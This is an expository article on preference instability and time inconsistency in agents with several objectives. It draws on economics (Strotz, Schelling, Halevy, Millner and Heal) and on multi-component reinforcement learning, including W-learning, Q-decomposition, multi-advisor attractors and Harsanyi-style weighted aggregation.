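# Preference instability and dynamic inconsistency in agents with several competing objectives

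## What it means for an agent with several objectives to choose inconsistently over time

Dynamic inconsistency, which economists also call time inconsistency, occurs when an agent ranks two courses of action one way in advance and the opposite way when it has to choose, though it has learned nothing in between that would explain the change. The agent may be a person, a household, a committee or a computer program. Economists have studied the problem since the 1950s, mostly in work on saving, addiction and self-control. Philosophers treat it as part of the theory of dynamic choice, which concerns choices made over a series of occasions. An agent with several objectives is especially susceptible because each choice requires settling how much each objective counts.

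An example adapted from Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) shows how an agent's ranking of two objectives can change over time. A traveller books a hotel room on a night when a late film is on television. She enjoys films but also wants to be rested in the morning. In the afternoon she ranks sleep above the film, but at eleven at night, with the television in front of her, she will rank the film above sleep. She foresees this, so she asks for a room without a television. Schelling adds that he would even pay extra for a room with the set disconnected.

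A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the options that the agent ranks higher. An objective is one of the things that the agent's choices should serve, and each objective has its own ranking or utility function. In this case, sleep ranks first if only rest matters, and the film ranks first if only amusement matters. A component, which many authors call a "subagent", is a part of the agent that pursues one objective and may at times decide what the agent does. Control is the power to decide the agent's next action.

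Components can share control through an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several objectives into one choice or ranking. A common rule multiplies an option's score on each objective by that objective's weight and adds the results. Suppose sleep scores 6 for rest and 0 for amusement, while the film scores 0 for rest and 5 for amusement. If both weights are 1, the traveller goes to sleep. If the weight of amusement rises to 1.5, the film wins by 7.5 to 6.

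The discount factor is a number, usually between 0 and 1, by which the agent multiplies a value for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 per day, 15 units tomorrow are worth 13.5 today, and 15 units the day after tomorrow are worth 12.15. A plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, such as reading for an hour and putting the light out at eleven. A policy assigns an action to every situation the agent might meet, such as putting the light out at eleven unless the airline cancels the morning flight. If the airline cancels and the agent keeps the light on past eleven, it departs from its plan but still follows its policy.

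### Three properties of choice over time

In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) argue that economists have conflated three properties of preferences, and they define each one separately. They study groups of people with unequal patience, but their definitions don't depend on this and apply equally well to one agent with several objectives.

Time moves in steps. Let h be the history, everything that has happened so far, and let c and d be continuations, each a complete list of what happens from now on. V_h(c) is the value the agent assigns to c at history h. The expression (a, c) means that a happens first and c follows, and after a the history is ha. Each property has to hold for every h, a, c and d.

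Time consistency:

V_h(a, c) ≥ V_h(a, d) if and only if V_ha(c) ≥ V_ha(d)

If an agent that is consistent over time thinks today that c would be at least as good as d after a, it still thinks so once a has happened. A plan that was best at the outset remains best as the agent carries it out.

Time invariance:

V_h(c) ≥ V_h(d) if and only if V_ha(c) ≥ V_ha(d)

The agent ranks futures the same way at every date, measuring delays from that date. If it would choose 10 units immediately over 15 units a day later, it would make the same choice on any day of the year. Past events then don't affect its rankings.

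Stationarity:

V_h(a, c) ≥ V_h(a, d) if and only if V_h(c) ≥ V_h(d)

Stationarity concerns only rankings made at a single date. Adding the same first step before both options, which delays both equally, does not change how the agent ranks them today. Tjalling Koopmans introduced the property in 1960, and Millner and Heal quote a later paper in which he and his co-authors warn that it implies nothing about how the agent will rank the future once a period has passed.

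Any two of these properties imply the third. The formulas compare c and d in only three ways: today with an immediate start, today with the start delayed behind a, and tomorrow with an immediate start. Each property requires a different pair of these comparisons to agree. If two properties hold, all three comparisons agree, so the third property holds too. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) proves this for single dated payments, and Millner and Heal observe that the result extends to whole streams. An inconsistent agent must therefore lack time invariance, stationarity, or both.

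None of the properties by itself implies another. Suppose an agent can have either 10 units on one day or 15 units a day later, and nothing otherwise. The table shows what four agents choose.

| How the agent values the units | Asked on Monday: 10 on Monday or 15 on Tuesday | Asked on Monday: 10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday | Asked on Tuesday: 10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
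| Discount factor of 0.9 a day at every date | 15 | 15 | 15 | All three |
| Half value for anything that is not immediate | 10 | 15 | 10 | Time invariance only |
| Double value for anything that arrives on Tuesday, no discount for delay | 15 | 10 | 10 | Time consistency only |
| Discount factor of 0.9 a day when judging on Monday, 0.5 when judging on Tuesday | 15 | 15 | 10 | Stationarity only |

An agent that halves the value of every reward that isn't immediate has what economists call present bias, in a simple version of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If it can take 10 units on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday, then on Monday it values them at 5 and 7.5, so it plans to wait for the 15. On Tuesday it applies the same rule, but the 10 units are now immediate and count in full, while the 15 still count as 7.5, so it takes the 10.

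An agent can favour a particular date, such as a Tuesday, without being inconsistent over time. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gives the example of a person who may value champagne on 26 September because the date is near, or because it is his birthday. If only the birthday matters, the weight he gives to that glass stays the same as the date approaches, so he never has reason to revise his plan. He does rank "champagne today" differently on the 25th and on the 26th, so his preferences are not time-invariant. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with wine on day 10, and concludes that stationarity has no intuitive appeal of its own, while time consistency has some.

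The agent with two discount factors matters most for what follows. Its patience is regular on any given day, but on Tuesday it abandons Monday's plan. An agent with a patient component in control on Monday and an impatient one in control on Tuesday would choose the same way. On Monday, nobody could tell the agent with two discount factors apart from the agent that has all three properties, because they give the same answers to both of that day's questions.

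Millner and Heal criticise a laboratory study by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv in which subjects chose on behalf of a group whose members had different discount factors. The subjects chose between 105 units now and 160 one period later, and then between 105 units one period from now and 160 two periods from now. Almost all of them violated stationarity, and Jackson and Yariv concluded that their collective preferences were inconsistent over time. But each subject made both choices on the same date. To test time consistency, an experimenter has to wait until the first period has passed and then ask the subjects to make the remaining choice again.

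Halevy ran a test of that kind with first-year economics students in Vancouver. Each question offered $100 at some date or an amount between $99 and $110 a week later, and Halevy recorded the amount at which the student switched to waiting. One question compared today with next week, and another compared week 4 with week 5. Four weeks later he repeated the second question, with the earlier payment now immediate. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 41 gave answers with all three properties, 15 were time consistent only, 12 were time invariant only and 25 were stationary only. The other 24 had none of the three, which is possible because the switching amount can take more than two values. In total, 61 students were inconsistent. Of these, 25 resembled the agent with two discount factors, and 12 resembled the agent with unchanging but non-stationary preferences. Only 3 of those 12 leaned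 towards the present. A repeat with 59 students and different incentives gave similar proportions. Present bias, the textbook explanation of broken plans, accounts for rather few of these cases.

### What does not count as dynamic inconsistency

Some of Halevy's reversals may have causes other than inconsistency, most obviously new evidence. Someone plans to cycle to work, hears at breakfast that a storm is coming, and takes the train. Her plan has changed but her policy has not, because the evening before she would already have chosen the train for a stormy day. If the earlier self would have made the same choice knowing what the later self knows, there was no inconsistency. Strotz sets new evidence aside by asking whether a person will stick to a plan even when his original expectations about his future desires and means turn out to be right.

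Information is hard to hold fixed outside such thought experiments. A student who runs short of money between week 0 and week 4 has learned something about week 4. In Halevy's experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 at every amount offered in at least one of the two lists with an immediate payment, and only 4 of them made time-invariant choices. He reads this as a sign of unforeseen need for cash. Excluding these 25 raises the share of consistent students from 48 to 55 per cent, so need for cash can explain some of the inconsistency but far from all of it. Learning and inconsistency can also occur together, since a student may be both short of cash and present-biased.

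A change of taste is harder to separate from inconsistency, partly because of the terms economists use. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, use "changing tastes" to describe the kind of decision-maker that Strotz modelled. Schelling makes a useful distinction within this category. People want different food at breakfast and at dinner, but someone who has just had breakfast can still order sensibly for the evening, because he now wants for the evening what he expects to want then. Two travellers might both expect to want to watch a film at night. One makes sure that her room has a television, while the other asks for a room without one because she expects that desire. Their tastes change in the same way between afternoon and night, but only the second traveller is inconsistent, because her afternoon ranking conflicts with the ranking she expects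 to have at night.

A foreseen change of taste is therefore a case of time inconsistency if the earlier self would like to block it, but not if the earlier self accepts it. Whether an unforeseen change is inconsistent depends on what the earlier self would have wanted had he known about it. A man might order a year's supply of coffee and then stop liking it. If he would have ordered less had he known, he made a forecasting error. If he would have wanted his later self to keep drinking coffee anyway, the two selves are in conflict, even though he did not foresee it.

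Intransitive preferences are a different problem, because an agent can have them at a single moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Jay, who can take one of three jobs. Job A is very stimulating and badly paid, job B is middling on both counts, and job C is dull and very well paid. Jay prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the difference in pay seems too small to justify giving up the more interesting work. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large. Neither a ranking from best to worst nor a value function V can represent these preferences, so the three definitions must be restated in terms of pairwise preference before they apply to him. Jay can then satisfy all three. For example, he may have the same preferences in January, about jobs that start in June, as he has in June. But he is vulnerable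 to a money pump, a series of trades that he finds acceptable one by one but that together leave him worse off than at the start.

The present-biased agent in the table is the opposite case. Its rankings on Monday and Tuesday are each transitive, but they conflict with each other. An agent can also have both faults. Jay might prefer A to B when he considers them in January and B to A when he considers them in June, and still have cyclic preferences on each date.

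Random choice can look like dynamic inconsistency. Suppose a diner who hardly cares whether she has soup or salad says "soup" when she books the table and "salad" when the waiter comes. An observer who sees only those two answers will record a reversal. But she might also have given two different answers if the restaurant had asked her twice during the booking call, and she would pay nothing to bind herself to the soup. Repeating a question at one date is therefore a good check for noise. Another is to see whether the reversals favour one direction, since pure noise should push as many people towards patience as towards impatience.

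On that second measure, Halevy's evidence is mixed. Of his 61 inconsistent students, 37 became more impatient when the payment came within reach and the other 24 became more patient, a split he could not distinguish statistically from even odds. If differences of a dollar or less between a student's two answers count as agreement, the consistent share rises to almost 60 per cent. In the questions with $10 at stake, however, the average student did become more impatient when the payment came within reach. This shift was clear in the main experiment but not in the repeat. Noise probably explains some of the reversals, but it would not by itself shift the average.

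### Where the idea came from, and three routes to inconsistency

Strotz's paper is the usual starting point in economics. He imagined a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over his life, is free to reconsider at any time, and multiplies the utility of each future date by a discount that depends on how far away that date is. Strotz found that the person will confirm his original plan whenever he looks at it again only if the discount factor is constant, so that the discount for a delay of t is kᵗ for some constant k. In his example, a person who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the division in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years is still the same. Strotz called this the "harmony case". Apart from any special attachment to calendar dates, it is an instance of the result above, because a discount that depends only on distance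 makes the agent time invariant, and a time-invariant agent can be consistent only if it is also stationary.

Strotz wrote that, for everyone else, the plan that is best today is generally one the person will not follow. He did not consider this plainly irrational if the person takes it into account, either by binding himself or by choosing only among plans he will actually follow. He compared the person to a family of brothers. The oldest living brother divides the yearly income of an estate, giving his own weights to everyone's interests. Each year the oldest dies and the next takes over with his own weights, so the family departs from its earlier plans even though no brother has changed his mind.

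Strotz's successive selves differ only in their position in time, whereas Schelling's can also differ in what they value. Two years before the lecture, in *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling recalled that as a boy he had seen a film about an Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. The boy who made that decision at bedtime was warm, and the boy who woke up cold in the night cursed him and resolved to put the blanket back the next day. But at the next bedtime the warm boy decided again, and he always left the blanket off. Schelling admitted that he still did not know whether the warm boy had been wrong. The definition of inconsistency does not settle that either, because it requires only that the two rankings conflict, not that one of them be wrong.

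Schelling doubted that discount rates alone, with an impatient self and a patient one, could explain such cases. To explain a person who scratches his hives in a frenzy and suffers for it almost at once, the rate would have to be something like 100 per cent an hour. He was also unsure that a man who resolves in December to run three miles every morning is far-sighted, since the man may have forgotten how unpleasant running is. In the lecture, Schelling contrasted the ordinary person, whose changing wishes are all governed by an evenhanded referee, with someone who has no such referee and whose several selves take turns in command. He claimed only that people act as if this were so. Other economists disagreed even with that. By Schelling's account, George Stigler and Gary Becker deny the phenomenon in their theory of stable tastes, while Gordon Winston and Howard Margolis keep the referee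 that he could not find.

In terms of objectives, Schelling's referee is an aggregation rule, and his contest for command is a contest among the objectives for control. Either can make an agent with several objectives choose inconsistently over time, as can a change in the objectives themselves.

When control moves from one component to another, the new component may reject the old one's plan, as the brothers do. Which property fails depends on what makes control move. If control depends on the date, with one component in charge on Monday and another on Tuesday, the agent as a whole is not time invariant. If an impatient component takes over whenever a reward is immediately available, the agent responds the same way on every date, and its behavior looks just like that of the present-biased agent in the table.

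An aggregation rule can also produce different choices at different dates, even when its weights never change. Millner and Heal give the example of twin sisters, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at sixty. A planner who cares equally about both divides the money in half. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha has. The planner applies the same rule with the same equal weights, considering only the future, and now takes some of Bertha's savings to give to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair, and they show that the planner could avoid it by changing the weights over time in a particular way. The same mathematics applies when the sisters are replaced by two objectives of one agent.

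Finally, the set of objectives may change. A firm that planned its factories for profit alone may adopt a limit on emissions and then rank the remaining steps of its plan differently. Time invariance fails because the firm judges the same future differently before and after the change. Whether time consistency also fails depends on whether the earlier plan provided for the new objective and whether the firm would have accepted that objective when it made the plan. In the extreme case, none of an agent's earlier concerns survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets such agents aside because inconsistency may be inevitable for them, and focuses on agents that still have lasting concerns but serve them badly.

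## When control passes from one component to another

Suppose that two components of one agent, a digger and a filler, share a body, a spade and a plot of ground. The digger's objective is an open hole, and the filler's is level ground. Each scores 1.5 for every day the ground is in its preferred state. Every act of digging or filling lowers both scores by 1, because the same body does the work. The digger controls the agent on odd days and the filler on even days, and each chooses its action based only on its score for that day.

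The ground starts level. On day one the digger compares 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for digging with 0 for leaving the ground alone, so it digs. On day two the filler makes the same calculation for filling and fills the hole. Over the two days, each component gains 1.5 from one day with the ground as it prefers and loses 2 from the two acts of work, for a total of −0.5. The cycle begins again on day three. If neither had touched the ground, the filler would have had 3 and the digger 0. Both would have been better off, so the alternation is Pareto-dominated, meaning that an available alternative is better for at least one objective and worse for none.

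This agent as a whole is dynamically inconsistent, because on day one it ranks a week with an open hole above a week of level ground, and on day two it reverses that ranking. The case resembles Strotz's brothers, except that here the component that loses control regains it every other day and bears the consequences of what the other component did in between.

Looking one day further ahead changes the result. If the digger expects the filler to undo its work tomorrow, digging is worth 0.5 today and −1 tomorrow, while leaving the ground alone is worth 0 on both days. The digger therefore stops, as it would at any discount factor above 0.5. But the two components cannot both hold back. If the filler would leave an open hole alone, digging for one day would bring the digger 0.5 at once and 1.5 on every day after that. Each component therefore holds back only as long as it expects the other to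 act. One of them permanently gets the outcome it prefers, and which one depends on their expectations of each other, not on how much either gains.

Accurate forecasts also fail to stop the daily alternation when each act lowers both components' payoffs by only 0.5. Digging then brings the digger 1 today and −0.5 tomorrow, which is still better than nothing, so both components keep working. Each gets 0.5 every two days. If they switched every ten days instead, each would have ten good days out of twenty and bear the loss from only two acts, for a total of 14, or 1.4 every two days. Daily alternation is therefore wasteful for both, but they have no way to hold each other to longer turns.

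### Bidding for control

With fixed turns, control changes regardless of the situation. Giving control to the component with the most urgent need avoids this, but can make an agent switch between needs too soon. In Marvin Minsky's example from *The Society of Mind*, an animal is hungry and thirsty, with food only in the north and water only in the south. It walks north and eats a little, but as soon as its hunger falls below its thirst, it sets off for the south, where it will arrive starving. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, calls this "dithering". One solution is to guarantee each component a minimum period of control. Humphrys preferred to let control change at any moment if the current situation justified it.

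His method builds on Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. Each component i keeps a value Q_i(x, a) for every state x and action a. This is the discounted reward that the component expects if the agent takes action a now and does what is best for that component ever after. When the agent takes action a in state x, receives reward r_i and arrives in state y, Q-learning moves the stored value a little way towards

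r_i + γ × (the highest value of Q_i(y, b) over all actions b)

where γ is the discount factor.

*W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) added a competition between such learners. In each state, every component proposes its own best action with a bid, called W, and the highest bidder takes control. Each loser then moves its bid towards the value it had expected from its own proposal minus the value it got, which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the new state. A bid thus measures how much a component loses when another one decides. The winner leaves its bid unchanged. If it updated too, its bid would sink towards zero, since a component in control loses nothing, and control would change hands forever.

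An example from Humphrys shows why it can be better to let the component with the most to lose decide, rather than the one with the most to gain. Component 1 values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and component 2 values them at 0 and 0.9. If the component with the highest value decides, component 1 picks the first action, for a total value of 1.1. Under W-learning, component 2 decides because it would lose 0.9 by giving way, while component 1 would lose only 0.1. Component 2 picks the second action, for a total of 1.9.

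The same rule gives an answer to the problem of Minsky's animal. Suppose drinking is worth 1, water is one step away, and the discount factor is γ. The thirsty component expects 1 if it decides now and γ if it has to wait a step, so it bids 1 − γ. With water two steps away, it expects γ or γ², so it bids γ − γ². If γ is 0.6, these bids are 0.4 and 0.24. Bids rise as a goal comes nearer, so a component that has almost reached its goal tends to keep control until it gets there. But the calculation assumes that a component that loses control on this step will get it on the next, which Humphrys himself questioned near the end of the thesis.

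### Values that assume future control

The assumption is more harmful when an agent adds its components' values together. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each component has its own reward function and learning process. It gives an arbitrator its value for every available action, rather than a bid or a recommended action, and the arbitrator picks the action with the largest sum. The agent can therefore choose a compromise that no component would have picked on its own, which some of the voting rules in other designs also allow.

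Russell and Zimdars found that the agent reaches the best overall policy if each component learns with Sarsa, but falls short of it if each uses Q-learning. The two algorithms differ only in how they value the next state. Q-learning uses the action that would be best there for the component, whereas Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes there.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, showed how badly the Q-learning version can fail, using an example with three actions. They call the components "advisors". Going left ends the episode and rewards component 1, going right ends it and rewards component 2, and waiting gives no reward and changes nothing. With both rewards set to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the sums are as follows.

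| Action today | Each component assumes that it will decide tomorrow | Both components assume that the agent will go left tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Right | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 |

In the middle column, both components value waiting at 0.9, but component 1's value assumes the agent will go left tomorrow and component 2's assumes it will go right. The agent can't do both, so no course of action is worth the combined 1.8. But 1.8 is the largest number in the column, so the agent waits. The numbers are the same every day, so it waits forever. With two equal rewards, this happens at any discount factor above 0.5.

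Laroche and colleagues compare the agent with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot choose between food and drink. They note that the donkey's options are equally good, so tossing a coin would save it, whereas this agent strictly prefers waiting to going left or right and would never toss the coin. They call such a state an "attractor" and show that one can arise even when the agent has no waiting action. In a maze with a wall to the south and three fruits nearby, every real move brings the agent closer to one fruit and takes it further from the other two. At a discount factor of 0.9, each such move scores 2.36, while walking into the wall scores 2.43.

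Humphrys identified the fault in 1996. He considered a rule that adds up the components' values and noted that the total describes what would happen if the agent followed several different policies at once. He concluded that maximising the components' combined reward over time requires going back to a single learner whose reward is the sum of theirs.

Laroche and colleagues found that the components can stay separate if each of them values actions under the joint policy, meaning what the agent as a whole will do. In place of the best next action for component i, the update uses f(y), the action with the largest sum in the next state y:

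Q_i(x, a) = expected value of r_i + γ × Q_i(y, f(y))

Applied to the example, this removes the error in two steps. Suppose first that the joint policy is to wait. Each component's value for waiting must then equal 0.9 times itself, which is possible only if it is 0. Going left has a sum of 1, so the agent goes left. Now that the joint policy is to go left, component 1 values waiting at 0.9 and component 2 values it at 0, as in the right-hand column of the table, and leaving at once remains the better choice. (The tie between left and right still needs some arbitrary rule.)

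In general, if all components evaluate the same policy with the same discount factor, and their weighted rewards add up to the total reward, then their weighted values add up to the value of that total reward. The sum therefore satisfies the equation that a single learner would solve, and the agent's policy is optimal for the total reward. This proof requires every component to observe the full state, but designers often use separate components so that each one needs to observe only a small part of it. A component that observes only one fruit lacks the information to reliably predict where the agent will go next. Laroche and colleagues could not guarantee that learning converges in this case, although it did in all their experiments.

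The experimenters tested the idea on Pac-Boy, a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. Each possible fruit position had its own component. When each component assumed it would control the agent in the future and used a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy walked to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, it collected fruit almost perfectly, because distant fruits counted for too little to hold it in place. Components that used the joint policy did nearly as well at 0.9. When the experimenters added random noise to the rewards, components with the low factor lost track of distant fruits. Those that used the joint policy did better, even when their noise had 100 times the variance. Lowering the discount factor therefore hides the error of assuming future control, but makes the agent short-sighted.

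The waiting agent fails differently from the digger and the filler. It makes the same choice every day, and no component abandons a ranking. Its values today are wrong because they assume a choice that it will not make tomorrow. Strotz's advice to choose only among plans that one will actually follow is the same remedy as valuing actions under the joint policy. This remedy corrects only the forecasts. That is enough for the Pac-Boy agents, because their arbitrator already pursues the sum of the objectives. It does not resolve the conflict when a single component takes over completely, as in the hole example when digging takes little effort.

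### One component restrains another

The models so far have competing components of the same kind. Economists who study self-control have mostly used unequal ones, pairing a short-sighted component that acts with a far-sighted one that can influence it at some loss of utility.

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, describe a person as a planner and a series of doers. Each doer exists for one period, and controls and cares only about spending in that period. The planner spends nothing, and its utility depends on the utilities of all the doers over the person's lifetime. Thaler and Shefrin liken the two to the owners and managers of a firm, whose interests also diverge. The planner can change what the doer finds rewarding, for example by attaching guilt to extravagance, which lowers the pleasure of spending. It can also impose rules that narrow the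 doer's options, such as a ban on borrowing.

If neither tool had drawbacks, the planner would fully control saving, and the person would save like the single far-sighted consumer of standard theory. Because both tools have drawbacks, the model makes two predictions that standard theory does not. People should accept a low interest rate on an account they cannot touch before Christmas, and a compulsory pension plan should raise a person's total saving. The standard consumer would offset much of the plan's effect by saving less elsewhere, but the planner has no reason to give up a restraint that someone else enforces.

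*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, 2006) models self-control as a game between one patient long-run self and a sequence of short-run selves. In each period, the long-run self moves first and can change the short-run self's preferences at a cost in utility. The short-run self then chooses the action. Both selves get the same utility from the current period and differ only in that the short-run self ignores all later periods. Fudenberg and Levine show that the game has the same outcome as if a single agent maximised the discounted sum of its utility minus the cost of self-control. In the simplest version, that cost is proportional to the utility that the short-run self gives up in the current period.

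The choice from the previous section between 10 units on Tuesday and 15 on Wednesday shows how this produces a reversal. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 a day, and resisting an immediate payment reduces utility by half of the immediate utility forgone. On Tuesday the 15 units are worth 13.5, but waiting means turning down 10 at once, which subtracts 5. Waiting is therefore worth 8.5, so the agent takes the 10. If it makes a binding choice between the same two payments on Monday, neither is available that day, so it has nothing to resist. It compares 9 with 12.15 and chooses the 15.

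The agent never abandons a plan, although an experimenter who recorded these two answers would call it inconsistent. On Monday it can foresee that, without a binding commitment, it will choose on Tuesday between 10 units without effort and 15 with effort. On Monday it values these at 9 and 7.65, so it already intends to take the 10. The binding choice offered 15 units without the effort of resisting, and the agent would give up as much as 3.15 units on Monday for that. Its ranking of complete futures, including the effort, is the same on both days, which is why Fudenberg and Levine call the time inconsistency "apparent".

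Fudenberg and Levine's model also predicts that, if self-control draws on limited mental resources, people will give in more often when something else is using those resources. They cite an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin in which people remembering a seven-digit number chose chocolate cake over fruit salad more often than people remembering a two-digit number. To fit this result, the cost of self-control in the model has to rise more than proportionally with the temptation, which conflicts with one of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms for temptation.

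Both models have trouble explaining why many of Halevy's inconsistent students became more patient as a payment drew near. The short-sighted component in each model always favours the present, so people should only become less patient. Noise may account for some of these students, but an agent whose control passes from an impatient component to a patient one would give the same answers. Neither model describes such an agent.

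### Whether separate components are worth having

A single learner that maximises the sum of all the rewards with one constant discount factor has one fixed ranking of futures. Its preferences can't switch from digging a hole on Monday to filling it in on Tuesday, and it never waits for two futures that can't both happen. Components that value actions under the joint policy solve the same equation, so they can match the single learner's best policy but not beat it. Supporters of separate components therefore need an advantage other than a better ideal policy, and they have mostly pointed to learning.

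In an early example, Humphrys simulated a house robot that had to pick up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to a plug to recharge. A single Q-learner scored 6.3 points per 100 steps, while W-learning scored 13.4. Giving control to the component with the highest value, a cruder rule than W-learning, scored 15.3, and a variant of W-learning in which components look up their losses directly instead of learning them scored 18.2. These results don't isolate the effect of competition, because the single learner had a much harder problem to learn. It had to cover 10.8 million combinations of state and action with neural networks, whereas each component needed only a small table. Its policy was far from the best available, since a program that Humphrys wrote by hand, with a strict order of priorities, scored 8.6. Humphrys also used an evolutionary search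 to tune the size of the components' rewards against the overall score.

Laroche and colleagues separated the two issues more clearly. They trained neural networks on 1,000 examples of positions in a small fruit-collecting task, each labelled with its exact value. Some networks learned the value of the best overall policy. Others learned the sum of the components' values, which wrongly assume that each component will have control in the future. With exact values, the best overall policy collected fruit far more efficiently than the policy based on the sum. With values learned from so few examples, the sum produced better results because the components' values were easier to learn. Networks learned faster still when they predicted each component's value separately. As the discount factor approached 1, however, the attractors returned and performance collapsed.

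Using separate learners also has design advantages. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Romoff (2016) argue in *Improving Scalability of Reinforcement Learning by Separation of Concerns* that each part of a task can then have a specialist, and that a designer can reuse a trained learner in a new task. A single learner trained on one summed reward has no separate part to reuse.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Zack Dulberg and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023) compares two designs for simulated agents that must keep several internal variables, comparable to hunger or thirst, near fixed levels. One design gave each variable its own Q-learner, and the other trained a single network on an overall measure of success. The agents with separate learners kept their variables closer to the target levels, adapted better when the environment changed,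 and coped better as the number of needs grew. They also explored without a separate exploration rule, because the most pressing need drove the agent into places that the other components had not yet learned about. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that these advantages may explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves.

The finding is about success at a task, not whether such an agent keeps to its plans. An agent that changes course often will see more of its surroundings, which helps it learn but wastes effort afterwards. Dulberg's components were also Q-learners, so they valued actions on the same mistaken assumption that kept Pac-Boy standing in the middle of the maze. Their agents may have avoided stalling because an unmet need kept growing, so standing still left them worse off. A task with goals that can wait indefinitely, like the choice between left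 and right, would be a harder test for this design.

Later work has taken a different approach to gaining the advantage in changing environments. In *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025), an agent selectively activates or weights several value functions so that it can learn new tasks without losing what it learned from old ones. These value functions come from variants of one learning algorithm and don't represent different objectives, so the paper is evidence for keeping several value functions, but not for letting conflicting objectives compete for control.

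## Rules for combining objectives, and which of them stay consistent

When no single component takes over, the agent needs an aggregation rule to make each choice, and some rules lead it to abandon its plans even though its objectives never change. To isolate the effect of the rule, suppose all the objectives share one discount factor and one set of beliefs about the future. This rules out differences in patience, which caused the inconsistency in Millner and Heal's case of the twin sisters.

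### Adding weighted values

The economist John Harsanyi gave the main argument for the weighted sum in 1955. He was writing about combining the preferences of a society's members, but his proof works equally well for the objectives of one agent. The proof concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and it has three premises.

1. Each objective's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
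2. The agent's overall ranking satisfies them too.
3. If two prospects are equally good for every objective, they are equally good overall. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Expected utility theory has four axioms. Completeness requires the ranking to compare any two prospects, and transitivity rules out cycles like Jay's. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a 30 per cent chance of A with C otherwise is better than a 30 per cent chance of B with C otherwise, and the same holds for any other probability above zero. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If a ranking satisfies all four axioms, it orders prospects by the expected value of some utility function.

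Harsanyi concluded that the overall value of a prospect must be a weighted sum of its values for the separate objectives, plus a constant. Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the same weights apply in every state and to every policy. The weights can be negative, which Pitis accepts so that the overall ranking can go against a deviant preference, such as a sociopath's. To guarantee positive weights, one must also assume that a prospect is better overall if it is better for one objective and worse for none.

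Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people and some fruit, and their explanation also fits the traveller in the hotel. Score rest and amusement from 0 to 1, and let V(x, y) be the overall value of a night that scores x for rest and y for amusement, with V(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. One is between a night that scores (x, y) and a night that scores (0, 0). The other is between (x, 0) and (0, y). In both, rest has an even chance of x or 0, and amusement has an even chance of y or 0. The two tosses are therefore equally good for each objective, and by Pareto indifference they are equally good overall. Because the overall ranking follows expected value,

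½ V(x, y) + ½ V(0, 0) = ½ V(x, 0) + ½ V(0, y)

and so V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y). Each of these two terms is proportional to its score. For rest, a certain score of x is as good as a probability x of the top score, so V(x, 0) is x times V(1, 0). The same holds for amusement. The result is V(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y, where w₁ is the overall value of perfect rest with no amusement and w₂ is the overall value of the reverse.

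Fixed weights and a common discount factor γ also give consistent plans. If action a brings objective i the reward r_i(a), and continuation c then has the value V_i(c) for that objective, the overall value of a followed by c is

Σ w_i r_i(a) + γ Σ w_i V_i(c)

When the agent compares two continuations that both follow a, the first term is the same for both, so the agent ranks them the same way today as it will tomorrow. The comparison doesn't depend on earlier rewards or on chance events that could have happened but didn't, so the agent can forget both. If each objective had its own γ, the sum would have no common γ to factor out, and this argument would fail.

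One objection to the weighted sum is that Harsanyi's premises don't determine the weights. An objective's ranking doesn't fix the zero point or unit of its utility scale, so the traveller could multiply all her scores for rest by 10 without changing how she ranks nights by rest alone. Unless she also divided the weight of rest by 10, she would then give up almost any film for a little sleep. To choose the weights, she has to judge how perfect rest with no amusement compares with the reverse, and she can't get this from either objective's ranking. In Harsanyi's original setting, this is the problem of comparing one person's welfare with another's. Any fixed weights keep the agent consistent, but an agent that makes the judgement afresh every morning may get different weights each time.

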